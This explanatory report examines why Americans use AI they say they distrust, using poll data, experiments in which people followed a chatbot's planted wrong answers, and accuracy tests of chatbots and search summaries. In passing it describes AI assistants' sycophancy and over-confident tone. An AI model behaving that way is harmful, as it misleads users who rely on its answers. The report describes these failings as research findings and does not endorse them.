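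## Explaining why people use AI they do not trust

Interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll did not ask people why they use AI, so the results can't explain why so many use AI they don't trust. There are at least five possible reasons. Mistakes may do them little harm, they may check the answers, or employers and search engines may put AI in front of them. Convenience may outweigh their doubts, or their stated trust may have little effect on whether they use AI. Several of these reasons could apply to the same person, but they lead to different predictions, and research from 2025 and 2026 tests some of them.

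### What users told Elon University

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,505 US adults, including 1,163 users of large language models, by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. The survey ran from May 14 to 18, 2026, and 65% of adults had used a large language model in the week before it.

The center compares this with 52% in early 2025, but Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) described that earlier group only as adults who "use" language models. If some of them used the models less than once a week, weekly use rose by more than 13 points.

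Many users thought AI had been good for them, and few thought it had done harm.

| Effect of AI use on the user's own | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to learn new skills | 52% | 5% |
| Written communication | 49% | 6% |
| Creativity | 45% | 8% |
| Critical thinking | 42% | 8% |
| Decision-making | 39% | 6% |
| Self-confidence | 37% | 7% |
| Leadership | 24% | 5% |
| Social skills | 18% | 9% |

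About half of them (51%) also felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts. Thirty-nine percent said they were growing too dependent on language models for answers, the same share felt at times that they were cheating, and 22% had felt manipulated.

These worries were much the same in the center's January 2025 survey. The Decoder reported that about half of users then thought the models made tasks too easy or encouraged laziness, more than a third felt too dependent, and 21% felt manipulated. In the same survey, 76% were satisfied with the models, although 23% had made serious mistakes because the models gave them wrong information. Elon's surveys, like Quinnipiac's, show use rising while people's doubts stayed about the same.

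Users were more optimistic about themselves than the public was about people in general. While 42% of users thought AI had improved their critical thinking, 55% of adults were not confident that other people would keep the ability to think critically. A likely reason is that most people believe they are above average, according to the researcher Lira Luttges, whom Fortune (2026) quotes in its report on a Wharton-led survey of Gen Z. People who are sure they can spot AI's mistakes may see little risk in using a tool they wouldn't trust others with.

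### When mistakes cost little

If people use AI mainly where a mistake does little harm, use should fall as the stakes rise. Evidence that people who have little trust in AI often act on its answers about their health or savings would count against this explanation.

Quinnipiac's March poll fits the idea that people use AI they don't trust when a mistake would matter little. In the poll, 51% had used AI to research "topics they are curious about", which doesn't often lead to a decision with serious consequences. Far fewer had asked for medical advice (20%) or personal advice (15%).

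Records of conversations also fit this explanation, though loosely. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that sorted 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by purpose. The largest categories were practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%), while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. But a category like "practical guidance" could include questions as different as how to boil an egg and how to treat a burn.

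Accurate information hardly matters for some uses of AI. A person who asks for a birthday picture may dislike the result but won't be misled by it. Someone who talks to a chatbot for company after a bad day doesn't need to believe what it says about history. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a separate survey in which 27% of adult internet users had significant social or emotional interactions with AI.

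The 20% of adults who sought medical advice from AI are the obvious difficulty in explaining why people use AI they do not trust. The poll's totals don't rule out that all of them were among the 24% of adults without low trust, but that is very unlikely. If they trusted AI as much as Quinnipiac's most frequent users did in 2025, 55% of them had low trust, or 11% of all adults (calculated).

Some of them may have asked only about minor health problems, but Rainie and Anderson found that many people use AI for serious matters. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), 49% of users said language models had played a role in managing a medical condition, and 29% said so for a major financial decision. The figure for a career change was 34% in the full report and 31% in the web summary. Navigator Research also found that many Americans regularly use AI, including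 for questions about health and budgeting, despite high levels of concern about it.

The way people use AI may also change. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* describes a journalist's reporting on users who began by asking what to cook or wear and went on to ask about careers, money and relationships. Low stakes would explain why these users started using AI, but not why they kept relying on it.

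Low stakes therefore probably explain much of the research use but not all of the medical use. AI can inform a serious decision without settling it. For example, a patient who uses AI to read up on a condition before seeing a doctor has a way to catch mistakes.

### When answers are cheap to check

An unreliable answer can still save time if it is quick to check. If this is why people with low trust use AI, we should expect them to check its answers more often than people with high trust do, and to use it mostly for questions whose answers are easy to verify.

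An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that finding an answer without AI takes 20 minutes and always succeeds. Asking a chatbot takes 2 minutes, but one answer in five is wrong. Checking takes 5 minutes, catches nine errors in ten and never rejects a correct answer. After catching an error, the person spends 20 minutes finding the answer without AI. The average times are

without checking = 2 + 0.2 × cost of a missed error

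with checking = 2 + 5 + (0.2 × 0.9 × 20) + (0.2 × 0.1 × cost of a missed error)

The loss from a missed error is the time needed to fix it later. All figures in this table are in minutes and are calculated from the invented numbers.

| Cost of a missed error | Without AI | Ask AI, don't check | Ask AI and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 10.8 |
| 60 | 20 | 14 | 11.8 |
| 600 | 20 | 122 | 22.6 |

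When a missed error would waste less than about 48 minutes, it is quickest to ask the chatbot and not check its answer. Between 48 minutes and nearly 8 hours, it is quickest to ask and check. Above that, it is quickest not to use AI. Someone who behaved this way would use the chatbot for most questions while knowing that a fifth of its answers were wrong.

The time it takes to check an answer can matter more than the error rate. If half of the chatbot's answers were wrong and a missed error wasted 60 minutes, asking and checking would take 19 minutes on average, slightly less than doing without AI. But if only a fifth were wrong and checking took 20 minutes, asking and checking would take 26.8 minutes on average, longer than doing without AI, while asking without checking would still take 14 minutes.

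Sixty-six percent of users told Rainie and Anderson that they checked AI's accuracy against other kinds of sources, and 46% said they compared answers from several models. Comparing models is a weaker check because two models can make the same mistake. About half (51%) said they had stopped using a particular chatbot because it performed poorly.

In the same survey, 73% of users followed AI recommendations always, most of the time or sometimes. At least 39% therefore both cross-checked AI's advice and followed it (calculated). The 73% is compatible with Quinnipiac's finding that 76% had low trust in AI, because Elon's researchers grouped "sometimes" with the high answers, while Quinnipiac's pollsters counted a similar answer as low.

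Poll answers about checking also call for some caution, because people may overstate a habit that sounds responsible, and someone who checks one AI answer in fifty can truthfully claim to check. In the May 2026 Morning Consult poll, about a quarter of adults said they had acted on AI advice in the past week without checking it. That could be sensible for low-stakes advice, such as what to have for dinner, but the poll doesn't show how much of the advice was low-stakes.

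### When employers and search engines supply the AI

People might also use AI because someone else decided they should. If so, use should be concentrated at work and in products that show AI answers that users didn't ask for. Heavy use in people's own time would count against this explanation.

Some people face workplace pressure to use AI. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required it. But this pressure can't explain most of the research use that Quinnipiac found. In the Quinnipiac poll, 63% of adults were employed and 32% of those were using AI to help them do their job, which is about 20% of all adults. Even if all of them had also used AI for research, 61% of research users would not be using it for a job (the 20% and 61% figures are calculated). Some of those people may have used AI at work in the past, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

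Elon's figures are also evidence that much AI use doesn't come from pressure at work. Rainie and Anderson found that 49% of adults who don't work used a language model weekly. Among ChatGPT users, 55% used it only for personal reasons and 6% only for business. Lira Luttges suggested in Fortune that some workers, particularly young ones, may even use AI for tasks where their employer doesn't want it, because they care more about getting the work done efficiently.

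If pressure explained much of the AI use among people with low trust, trust should be lowest in the groups where workers use AI most. The Quinnipiac University Poll's results by income are mixed. In households earning $100,000 to $200,000, 41% of workers used AI for their job and 14% of adults had high trust in it, which fits this pattern. Above $200,000, 62% of workers used it, but 32% of adults had high trust, the highest share of any income group.

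Search engines show AI summaries to people who never chose to use AI. Pew Research Center collected 68,879 Google searches that 900 adults made in March 2025, and 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. Summaries appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words, 53% of those of ten words or more, and 60% of those that began with a question word such as "who" or "why". People are therefore most likely to see a summary when they are researching something.

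Most of this exposure is probably not counted in Quinnipiac's 51%. Search defaults can explain why people who avoid chatbots still see AI answers, but not why so many others open a chatbot.

### When convenience outweighs doubt

People may also know that an answer could be wrong and use it anyway because it is quick. This differs from the checking explanation, in which they still benefit after allowing for errors. People who put convenience first may save 20 minutes today but lose a day next month. In the invented example, they skip the check even though a missed error would lose them 600 minutes.

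People may doubt much of the news in their social media feeds and still get news there, because it is free and already on the screen. AI summaries in search results work in much the same way. Chatbots are less similar because users have to type a question, whereas people often come across news in a feed while looking for something else.

Chatbots are becoming a source of news. Rainie and Anderson were told by 31% of language model users that they used the models for news. Pew's February 2026 figure was 13% of adults, according to *Довіри мало. Лише 16% американців вважають, що ШІ принесе користь суспільству* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

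If convenience is the reason, people should value AI's help without thinking well of AI in general. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults thought AI made them more productive and 5% thought it made them less so (also reported by InternetUA). But only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society (Novak, 2026, *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*). The half of Elon's users who admitted to taking shortcuts also fit this explanation. So do the people in Yu and colleagues' study, who used a chatbot for more simple tasks than a separate group said they would prefer to.

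Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity. During the break, some asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI, so AI was convenient but not necessary for those tasks.

The longer break also made participants slightly less lonely and led them to meet more people in person. Using AI for convenience may therefore harm users in ways they don't notice, besides giving them wrong answers. But the experiment was about social life, so it doesn't show whether the people who found AI most convenient were also the ones who doubted it.

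Convenience doesn't always outweigh doubt. Half of the users Elon surveyed had dropped a chatbot that performed poorly, and most adults who never use chatbots told Pew that distrust was one of their reasons. Doubt seems to influence whether people use AI and which tool they choose, but it may have less influence once they have an answer.

### When stated distrust does not guide behavior

People may say they doubt AI but still treat its answers as true. If so, how much they say they trust AI would be a poor predictor of whether they accept its wrong answers.

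Pew Research Center's browsing study shows what people did rather than what they said. The researchers repeated the participants' searches in April to see which ones produced an AI summary. The typical summary was 67 words long, and 88% cited at least three sources, so readers usually had sources to check.

| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
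| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Hardly anyone opened the cited sources. People may have believed the summaries, but they may also have ignored them or checked them later in a way that the study didn't count. Searches with summaries were also more often long questions, which a short paragraph may be enough to answer. Even without a summary, people clicked on a result in only 15% of visits. The study didn't measure trust, so it can't show whether less trusting people clicked more.

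Users' claims that they cross-check can still be true, because a person who checks only important answers would leave most summaries unchecked. But the 1% figure suggests that checking is far from routine.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured trust and reliance in the same people. In three experiments, participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

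Some participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants worked without a chatbot. The other 238 could use one and consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

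As a result, participants with the chatbot did much better than those without it when it was right and worse when it was wrong. They were also more confident, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it.

Another experiment had 450 participants. The researchers paid some of them 20 cents per correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The columns for the chatbot include puzzles on which participants chose not to consult it.

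| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers with payment and feedback, compared with 20.0% without them. This partly supports the low-stakes explanation, because people were more careful when accuracy mattered and they could see their mistakes. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Because participants received the payment and feedback together, the experiment can't show which one helped.

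In a further experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. When the chatbot was wrong, the time limit cut the share of correct answers from 20.4% to 12.1% among participants who consulted it at least twice. People in a hurry may be the most tempted to ask AI and may have the least time to notice a mistake.

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt AI's answers with little scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents their theory to managers, including the claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The experiments show that many people accept a chatbot's wrong answer to a tricky puzzle, but they don't establish that broader claim.

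### Does low trust protect users?

The experiments show that stated trust has some bearing on how people use AI. Shaw and Nave found that participants with more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. In the first experiment, an increase in trust of one standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5.

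Starting from the average of 79.8%, participants one standard deviation below average in trust would still have followed roughly half of the wrong answers they received (calculated). This is approximate because it applies a statistical model's result to a simple average, but it suggests that low trust reduces the risk of following wrong answers without removing it.

Low trust protected people most clearly when it kept them away from the chatbot. In the experiment with the time limit, participants who consulted it no more than once trusted AI less on average than those who used it more. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no clear difference to how well these infrequent users did. They avoided its mistakes but also missed its correct answers. The people in Quinnipiac's 51% have already used AI for research, so low trust hasn't protected them in this way.

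Ordinary users may do better than these participants. The researchers told online participants not to use outside help, while many of Elon's users say they look answers up. The puzzles also have wrong answers that feel right, which makes mistakes unusually hard to notice. But someone who asks about an unfamiliar medical condition may be even less likely to notice an error.

Participants also rated their trust after the puzzles, not before. Someone who had just relied on the chatbot may have reported more trust in order to be consistent, which would make the link between trust and reliance look stronger than it is.

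These results weaken O'Neill's 2025 reassurance that skepticism makes it safer to use AI for research. People can express skepticism in a survey and still accept a particular answer, especially if it is fluent and nothing looks wrong. The 76% figure for low trust therefore doesn't measure how many people are on guard when they use AI.

### Is it a contradiction?

Jaiswal's word "contradiction" is too strong for what the poll found. Most of the people with low trust said they could trust AI information "only some of the time", and it is consistent to use such a source some of the time. Jaiswal was closer to the evidence a year earlier, in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) release, when describing the public as "drawing lines based on trust, lived experience, and who stands to gain or lose".

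Whether it is reasonable to use AI despite low trust depends on what people do with the answer. If two people who both told Quinnipiac they trust AI "only some of the time" ask a chatbot whether they can take two medicines together, one might confirm the answer with a pharmacist while the other simply takes the pills. The poll would not distinguish between them, although only the first let doubt affect the decision. Neither would need to check a film recommendation, because a bad one does little harm.

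An employee who has to use AI can doubt it without being inconsistent. If the job leaves no time to check the AI's output, responsibility shifts to the employer. Using AI for convenience is harder to judge, because skipping the check can be sensible when choosing a film but reckless when choosing a medicine.

The worrying case is someone who distrusts AI in general but believes the particular answer it gives them. The experiments show that this happens, at least with puzzles, but they don't measure how common it is among American adults. To find out, a pollster would need to ask the same people how much they trust AI, what they last used it for, whether they checked the answer and how serious a mistake would have been for them.

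## Judging whether the low trust is warranted

Whether people trust AI too little depends on how often its answers are right, which a poll could not show even if it recorded what people asked and whether they checked the answers.

### What calibrated trust requires

Trusting a machine too much or too little can do harm. In their review of automation research, Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting what it can do. In one example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. With a chatbot, disuse might mean ignoring a correct warning that two medicines are dangerous together.

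Trust is well calibrated when it matches how often the system is right on the task at hand, so high trust suits some tasks and low trust suits others. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of history questions and 55% of questions about local election rules, and someone asks equal numbers of both. A person who expects it to be right 75% of the time on both subjects has the correct average, but will doubt too many of the history answers and believe too many of the election ones, unlike a person who expects 95% on history and 55% on election rules.

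Quinnipiac asked about "the information generated by AI" without naming a task or tool, so these two people could easily give the same answer. Accuracy tests can show which answers are reasonable for which tasks, but not whether the public as a whole is right to have low trust.

### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those with no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time.

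They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which requires a model to be right across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. The share of individual answers they got wrong could be lower than 14%, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time (calculated). The single-try figure is the more useful one for someone with one question, but someone who wants AI to read receipts every day without supervision needs the stricter measure.

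The test probably makes the models look worse than they are on ordinary questions. The researchers started only from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Of the remaining mistakes, 73% were about what a picture shows, which matters little to someone typing a question about history. But the test covers skills such as counting and arithmetic more than looking up facts, so it is weak evidence about the research that half of Quinnipiac's respondents had done with AI.

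### Search, news and shopping

Factual-accuracy tests from 2026 give lower figures, which vary a lot. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes an NPR report on a study of seven AI tools, which Dewey Square Group conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the mistakes were serious enough that a voter who believed them might, for example, miss a deadline.

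Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. A third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. If the figures are roughly right, two voters who use different chatbots could reasonably have very different levels of trust in AI.

The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports a much more alarming result from a test in which 86% of 220 shopping questions led to a repeatable factual conflict. Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, asked free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity each question five times. One wrong answer is enough to cause a conflict, so the 86% is not an error rate. If eight versions each got 22% of questions wrong, independently of one another, at least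 one would be wrong on 86% of them (calculated).

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) tested chatbots on harder material, asking about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several repeated misinformation even after Full Fact had published articles correcting the claims. But questions about hoaxes are a poor guide to how often AI is wrong in general.

The best test of AI answers to ordinary factual questions comes from early 2026, close to Quinnipiac's March survey. At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi checked the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports results from 4,326 searches, covering the Overviews before and after Google moved to a newer model. The questions came from SimpleQA, a standard test of short factual questions. The last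 row of the table is calculated.

| AI Overviews | With Gemini 2 | With Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Share of correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Share of all answers that were correct and supported | 54% | 40% |

As the summaries became more accurate, they also became harder to check. If the trust question is about how often AI is right, 91% fits "most of the time", but 40% fits "only some of the time" if the question is about how often a person has good grounds to believe AI, at least for people who have only the links to go on.

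Google said the study had "serious holes". One possible weakness is that AI models did the marking. Oumi says that GPT-5 judged whether each answer was correct and that one of its own models judged whether the sources supported it. Oumi then adjusted the results using a sample that people had checked by hand.

Newer research also found gaps between Google's summaries and their sources, but smaller ones. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports that the cited sources did not support one claim in nine. This figure is lower partly because the study counted individual claims rather than whole answers, and one unsupported claim can make a whole answer count as flawed. An unsupported claim can still be true.

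The most widely quoted figure on AI and news comes from an older study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) found significant problems in 45% of AI assistants' responses to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 45% includes poor sourcing, a problem in 31% of responses. According to the EBU's press release (2025), 20% had major accuracy problems, and there was some improvement on an earlier BBC study.

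These results describe the assistants of 2025, and companies have since replaced the models behind them. Journalists still cite the 45%, as in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026). Anyone who quotes it should give the year and avoid calling it an error rate.

### Medical questions

The most impressive results are in medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The study, published in *Science* on October 22, tested the system on 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO began each case with limited information, then asked questions and ordered tests before settling on a diagnosis.

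EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of complex cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked individually, so the study doesn't show how the system compares with a team of specialists.

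Asking a chatbot for medical advice is very different from the simulation, where the facts of each case came from a medical record. A member of the public describes symptoms from memory and may leave out the one that matters. MAI-DxO could also order a blood test and read the result, whereas a chatbot can only suggest one.

Every simulated case also had a diagnosis to find, but people ask other kinds of questions too, such as whether to wait until morning or whether they can stop taking a pill. An assistant that is excellent at diagnosing rare diseases could still alarm healthy people about headaches. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will talk to the system themselves, which should better show how well it handles real descriptions of symptoms.

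The study is therefore strong evidence that AI can be very good at diagnosis, which makes "hardly ever" look wrong as a judgment of what medical AI can do. It is only weak evidence that the 20% of adults who had asked AI for medical advice by March 2026 got good answers.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People have reason to be cautious even with a highly accurate tool, because they may not be able to tell which answers are wrong. Someone who asks ten factual questions of a tool that is right 91% of the time has a 61% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (calculated).

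AI assistants often sound as sure when they are wrong as when they are right. A guide accompanying the 2025 BBC/EBU news study lists an over-confident tone among their common failings, along with invented sources and sources that are hard to check. It also lists sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. If a question reveals a mistaken belief, the assistant may repeat that belief in its answer.

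People also seem poor at catching such errors, at least in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where participants followed a chatbot's wrong answers nearly as often as its correct ones.

In Quinnipiac's March survey, 56% of adults were very or somewhat confident that they could tell an authentic video from an AI-generated fake. Confidence was highest among those born in 1997 or later, at 76% (calculated), yet 38% of this group had shared a video that they later found out was AI-generated. Among people born from 1928 to 1945, 21% were confident (calculated) and 12% had shared such a video. These figures show that confident people can still be fooled, but they don't prove that young adults are worse at spotting fakes, because young adults probably share more videos and may be quicker to find out that one was fake.

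According to the New York Times article, some technologists worry that the average person may not realize AI Overviews need double-checking. The 76% with low trust in AI suggests that most Americans do realize this in a general way, but they lack a way to know which answers to check.

### Where "hardly ever" goes too far

The answer "hardly ever", which 27% gave, is harder to defend. In the 2026 tests, AI was right on at least 86% of questions about voting (calculated) and 91% of short factual questions. The best models were right on at least 96% of easy questions. Even the chatbot that did worst on voting was right about two times in three. Someone who believes almost nothing that AI generates will reject far more true answers than false ones.

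Some of these people may have been thinking of fake videos rather than chatbots. Others may have had little experience with AI tools, since people who had never used them gave more than half of the "hardly ever" answers in 2025. A person who asks only about local or very recent events might also be right to trust AI less than the averages suggest.

People may also be judging older tools. Google cut the error rate of its AI Overviews from 15% to 9% by changing the model, a 40% reduction (calculated). Oumi ran both of its tests between Quinnipiac's two surveys or around the time of the second. Quinnipiac found no rise in trust, though it could have missed a small one. People who gave up on a chatbot after a bad answer in 2024 would have had no reason to notice the improvement.

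Weaker tools are also still in use. Kelly and colleagues tested fast models, which are generally cheaper to run, alongside the leading ones. Scores on the strict measure of consistency ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Someone who has only used a model near the bottom of that range has good reason to doubt it, but would be wrong to apply the same doubt to every AI tool.

High trust can also be excessive. The 3% who thought they could trust AI information "almost all of the time" would be about right for easy questions asked of the best models, but overconfident about registration deadlines.

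### What the medical-scan question measures

In its question about medical scans, Quinnipiac told respondents to assume that the AI was more accurate than a human, so the question looks like a good test of whether people would trust AI that deserved it. Still, 81% wanted both the AI and a human, and only 3% wanted the AI alone. O'Neill took this as a sign of low trust.

But someone who accepts that the AI is more accurate can still want both the AI and a doctor to read their scan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI misses 5 tumors in 100 and a doctor misses 10. If their misses are unrelated, and a patient gets further tests whenever either one flags a possible tumor, the pair would miss one tumor in 200. Breast-screening programs in several European countries already have two people read each scan, because one may catch what the other misses.

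The benefit depends on how the doctor and the AI work together. If the doctor misses every tumor the AI misses, the pair misses 5 in 100, no better than the AI alone. If the doctor always overrules the AI when they disagree, the pair misses 10. Using both also means more false alarms. If the AI wrongly flags 5 healthy patients in 100 and the doctor 8, together they could flag nearly 13 (calculated). So "both" is a sensible choice, but not necessarily the most accurate one.

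The poll's breakdowns by group can help compare the two readings. If wanting both were a sign of low trust, groups that distrust AI more should choose both more often.

| Group, March 2026 | Can trust AI "hardly ever" | Human alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $50,000 | 36% | 20% | 72% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 22% | 10% | 88% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 23% | 9% | 89% |
| Over $200,000 | 17% | 8% | 85% |
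| No degree | 32% | 16% | 78% |
| Four-year degree | 19% | 10% | 87% |
| Women | 27% | 17% | 78% |
| Men | 27% | 10% | 85% |

The opposite is true by income and education. The groups most likely to answer "hardly ever" were less likely to want both and more likely to want the human alone. If the two lowest income groups had about 300 respondents each, the gaps between them exceed the margins of error for those gaps, which are 7 to 8 points (calculated). Men and women are an exception, since equal shares answered "hardly ever", although women were less likely to have high trust.

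Group figures can't show what individuals were thinking, and people with low incomes may have had other reasons to prefer a doctor, such as bad experiences with automated systems. Still, the pattern suggests that distrust of AI is mainly among the 14% who wanted the human alone. The 81% look more like people who want a second opinion, or someone to explain the result and answer for a mistake.

O'Neill's reading could still be right about some of them. A pollster could test this by asking the reverse question, in which the human is proven more accurate than the AI. If most people still wanted both, they would be showing a preference for second opinions. If most chose the human alone, low trust in AI would be the better explanation.

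### What could bring trust into line with accuracy

Trust in AI is too low for some tasks and too high for others, so people need information that helps them tell good answers from bad ones, not persuasion to trust AI more or less overall. AI companies and others could provide that information by showing sources, stating uncertainty, allowing outside tests and disclosing where AI is in use.

Sources let people check an answer, but they can also make it seem more reliable than it is. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which trust in AI answers depended on the news brands they cited. Relying on the brand makes sense only if the cited article supports the answer. Oumi and the researchers Petrova reported on both found many cases in which the sources did not.

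Few people click the links in AI answers to check them. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they follow the links. People may click even less often than they say, since those in Pew's browsing study clicked a cited source on 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. Quoting the relevant passage next to each claim would probably help more than a link, because readers could check it in seconds.

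Google prints a warning under its AI search answers that they may include mistakes. The warning is the same whether or not the answer is right, so it may lower trust in general but can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. A useful statement of uncertainty would vary from answer to answer and be accurate, so that about nine in ten answers marked "90% sure" were right. Chatbots don't yet seem to do this well. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the charity Full Fact's AI Trust Benchmark, says they have a "confidence problem".

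Until they improve, asking the same question again is a rough substitute. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the five best models could solve every group of related questions given four tries, so many of their failures were lapses that a second try might reveal. But repetition won't reveal an error that a chatbot makes every time. The conflicts in Product.ai's shopping test were repeatable, so comparing two chatbots would have revealed more of them than asking one twice.

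Outside testing can provide a separate error rate for each tool and task, which links and warnings do not. A voter who learned that one chatbot answered questions about voting incorrectly one time in ten and another one time in three would know which to avoid. There is no good evidence yet on whether such results reach ordinary users or change how much they trust a tool.

Test results also go out of date quickly, and people still use the EBU's 2025 figures, so testers need to repeat their tests. Many testers have something to gain. Oumi used its own product to judge Google's sources, Product.ai sells the kind of checking that its study recommends, and *Humanity's First Exam* comes from researchers at Google, which makes some of the models they tested. Their results may still be right, but these interests are a reason to value tests by several groups that publish their methods.

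The public's clearest demand is for disclosure. In March 2026, 76% of adults told Quinnipiac that businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, while 12% thought they were doing enough. These results were largely unchanged from April 2025. On a separate question, 76% also had low trust in AI information. The match is a coincidence, though at least 52% of adults must have given both answers (calculated).

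The trust and transparency questions also measure different things. Low trust hardly varied by party, whereas 84% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans thought businesses were not transparent enough. The transparency question would cover companies that screen job applicants with AI as well as those that publish AI-written text, and people's answers probably reflect their view of business as much as their view of AI. More openness from businesses might satisfy people without changing how much they trust a chatbot.

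Labels are the most common form of disclosure, but many people don't notice any. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that an average of 24% of respondents across nine countries had seen a label in the past week saying that content was made with AI. Such a label can correct viewers who mistake an AI-generated video for a real one. It helps less with written information, because it appears on accurate and inaccurate text alike. Readers would learn more if the label also said whether a person had checked the facts.
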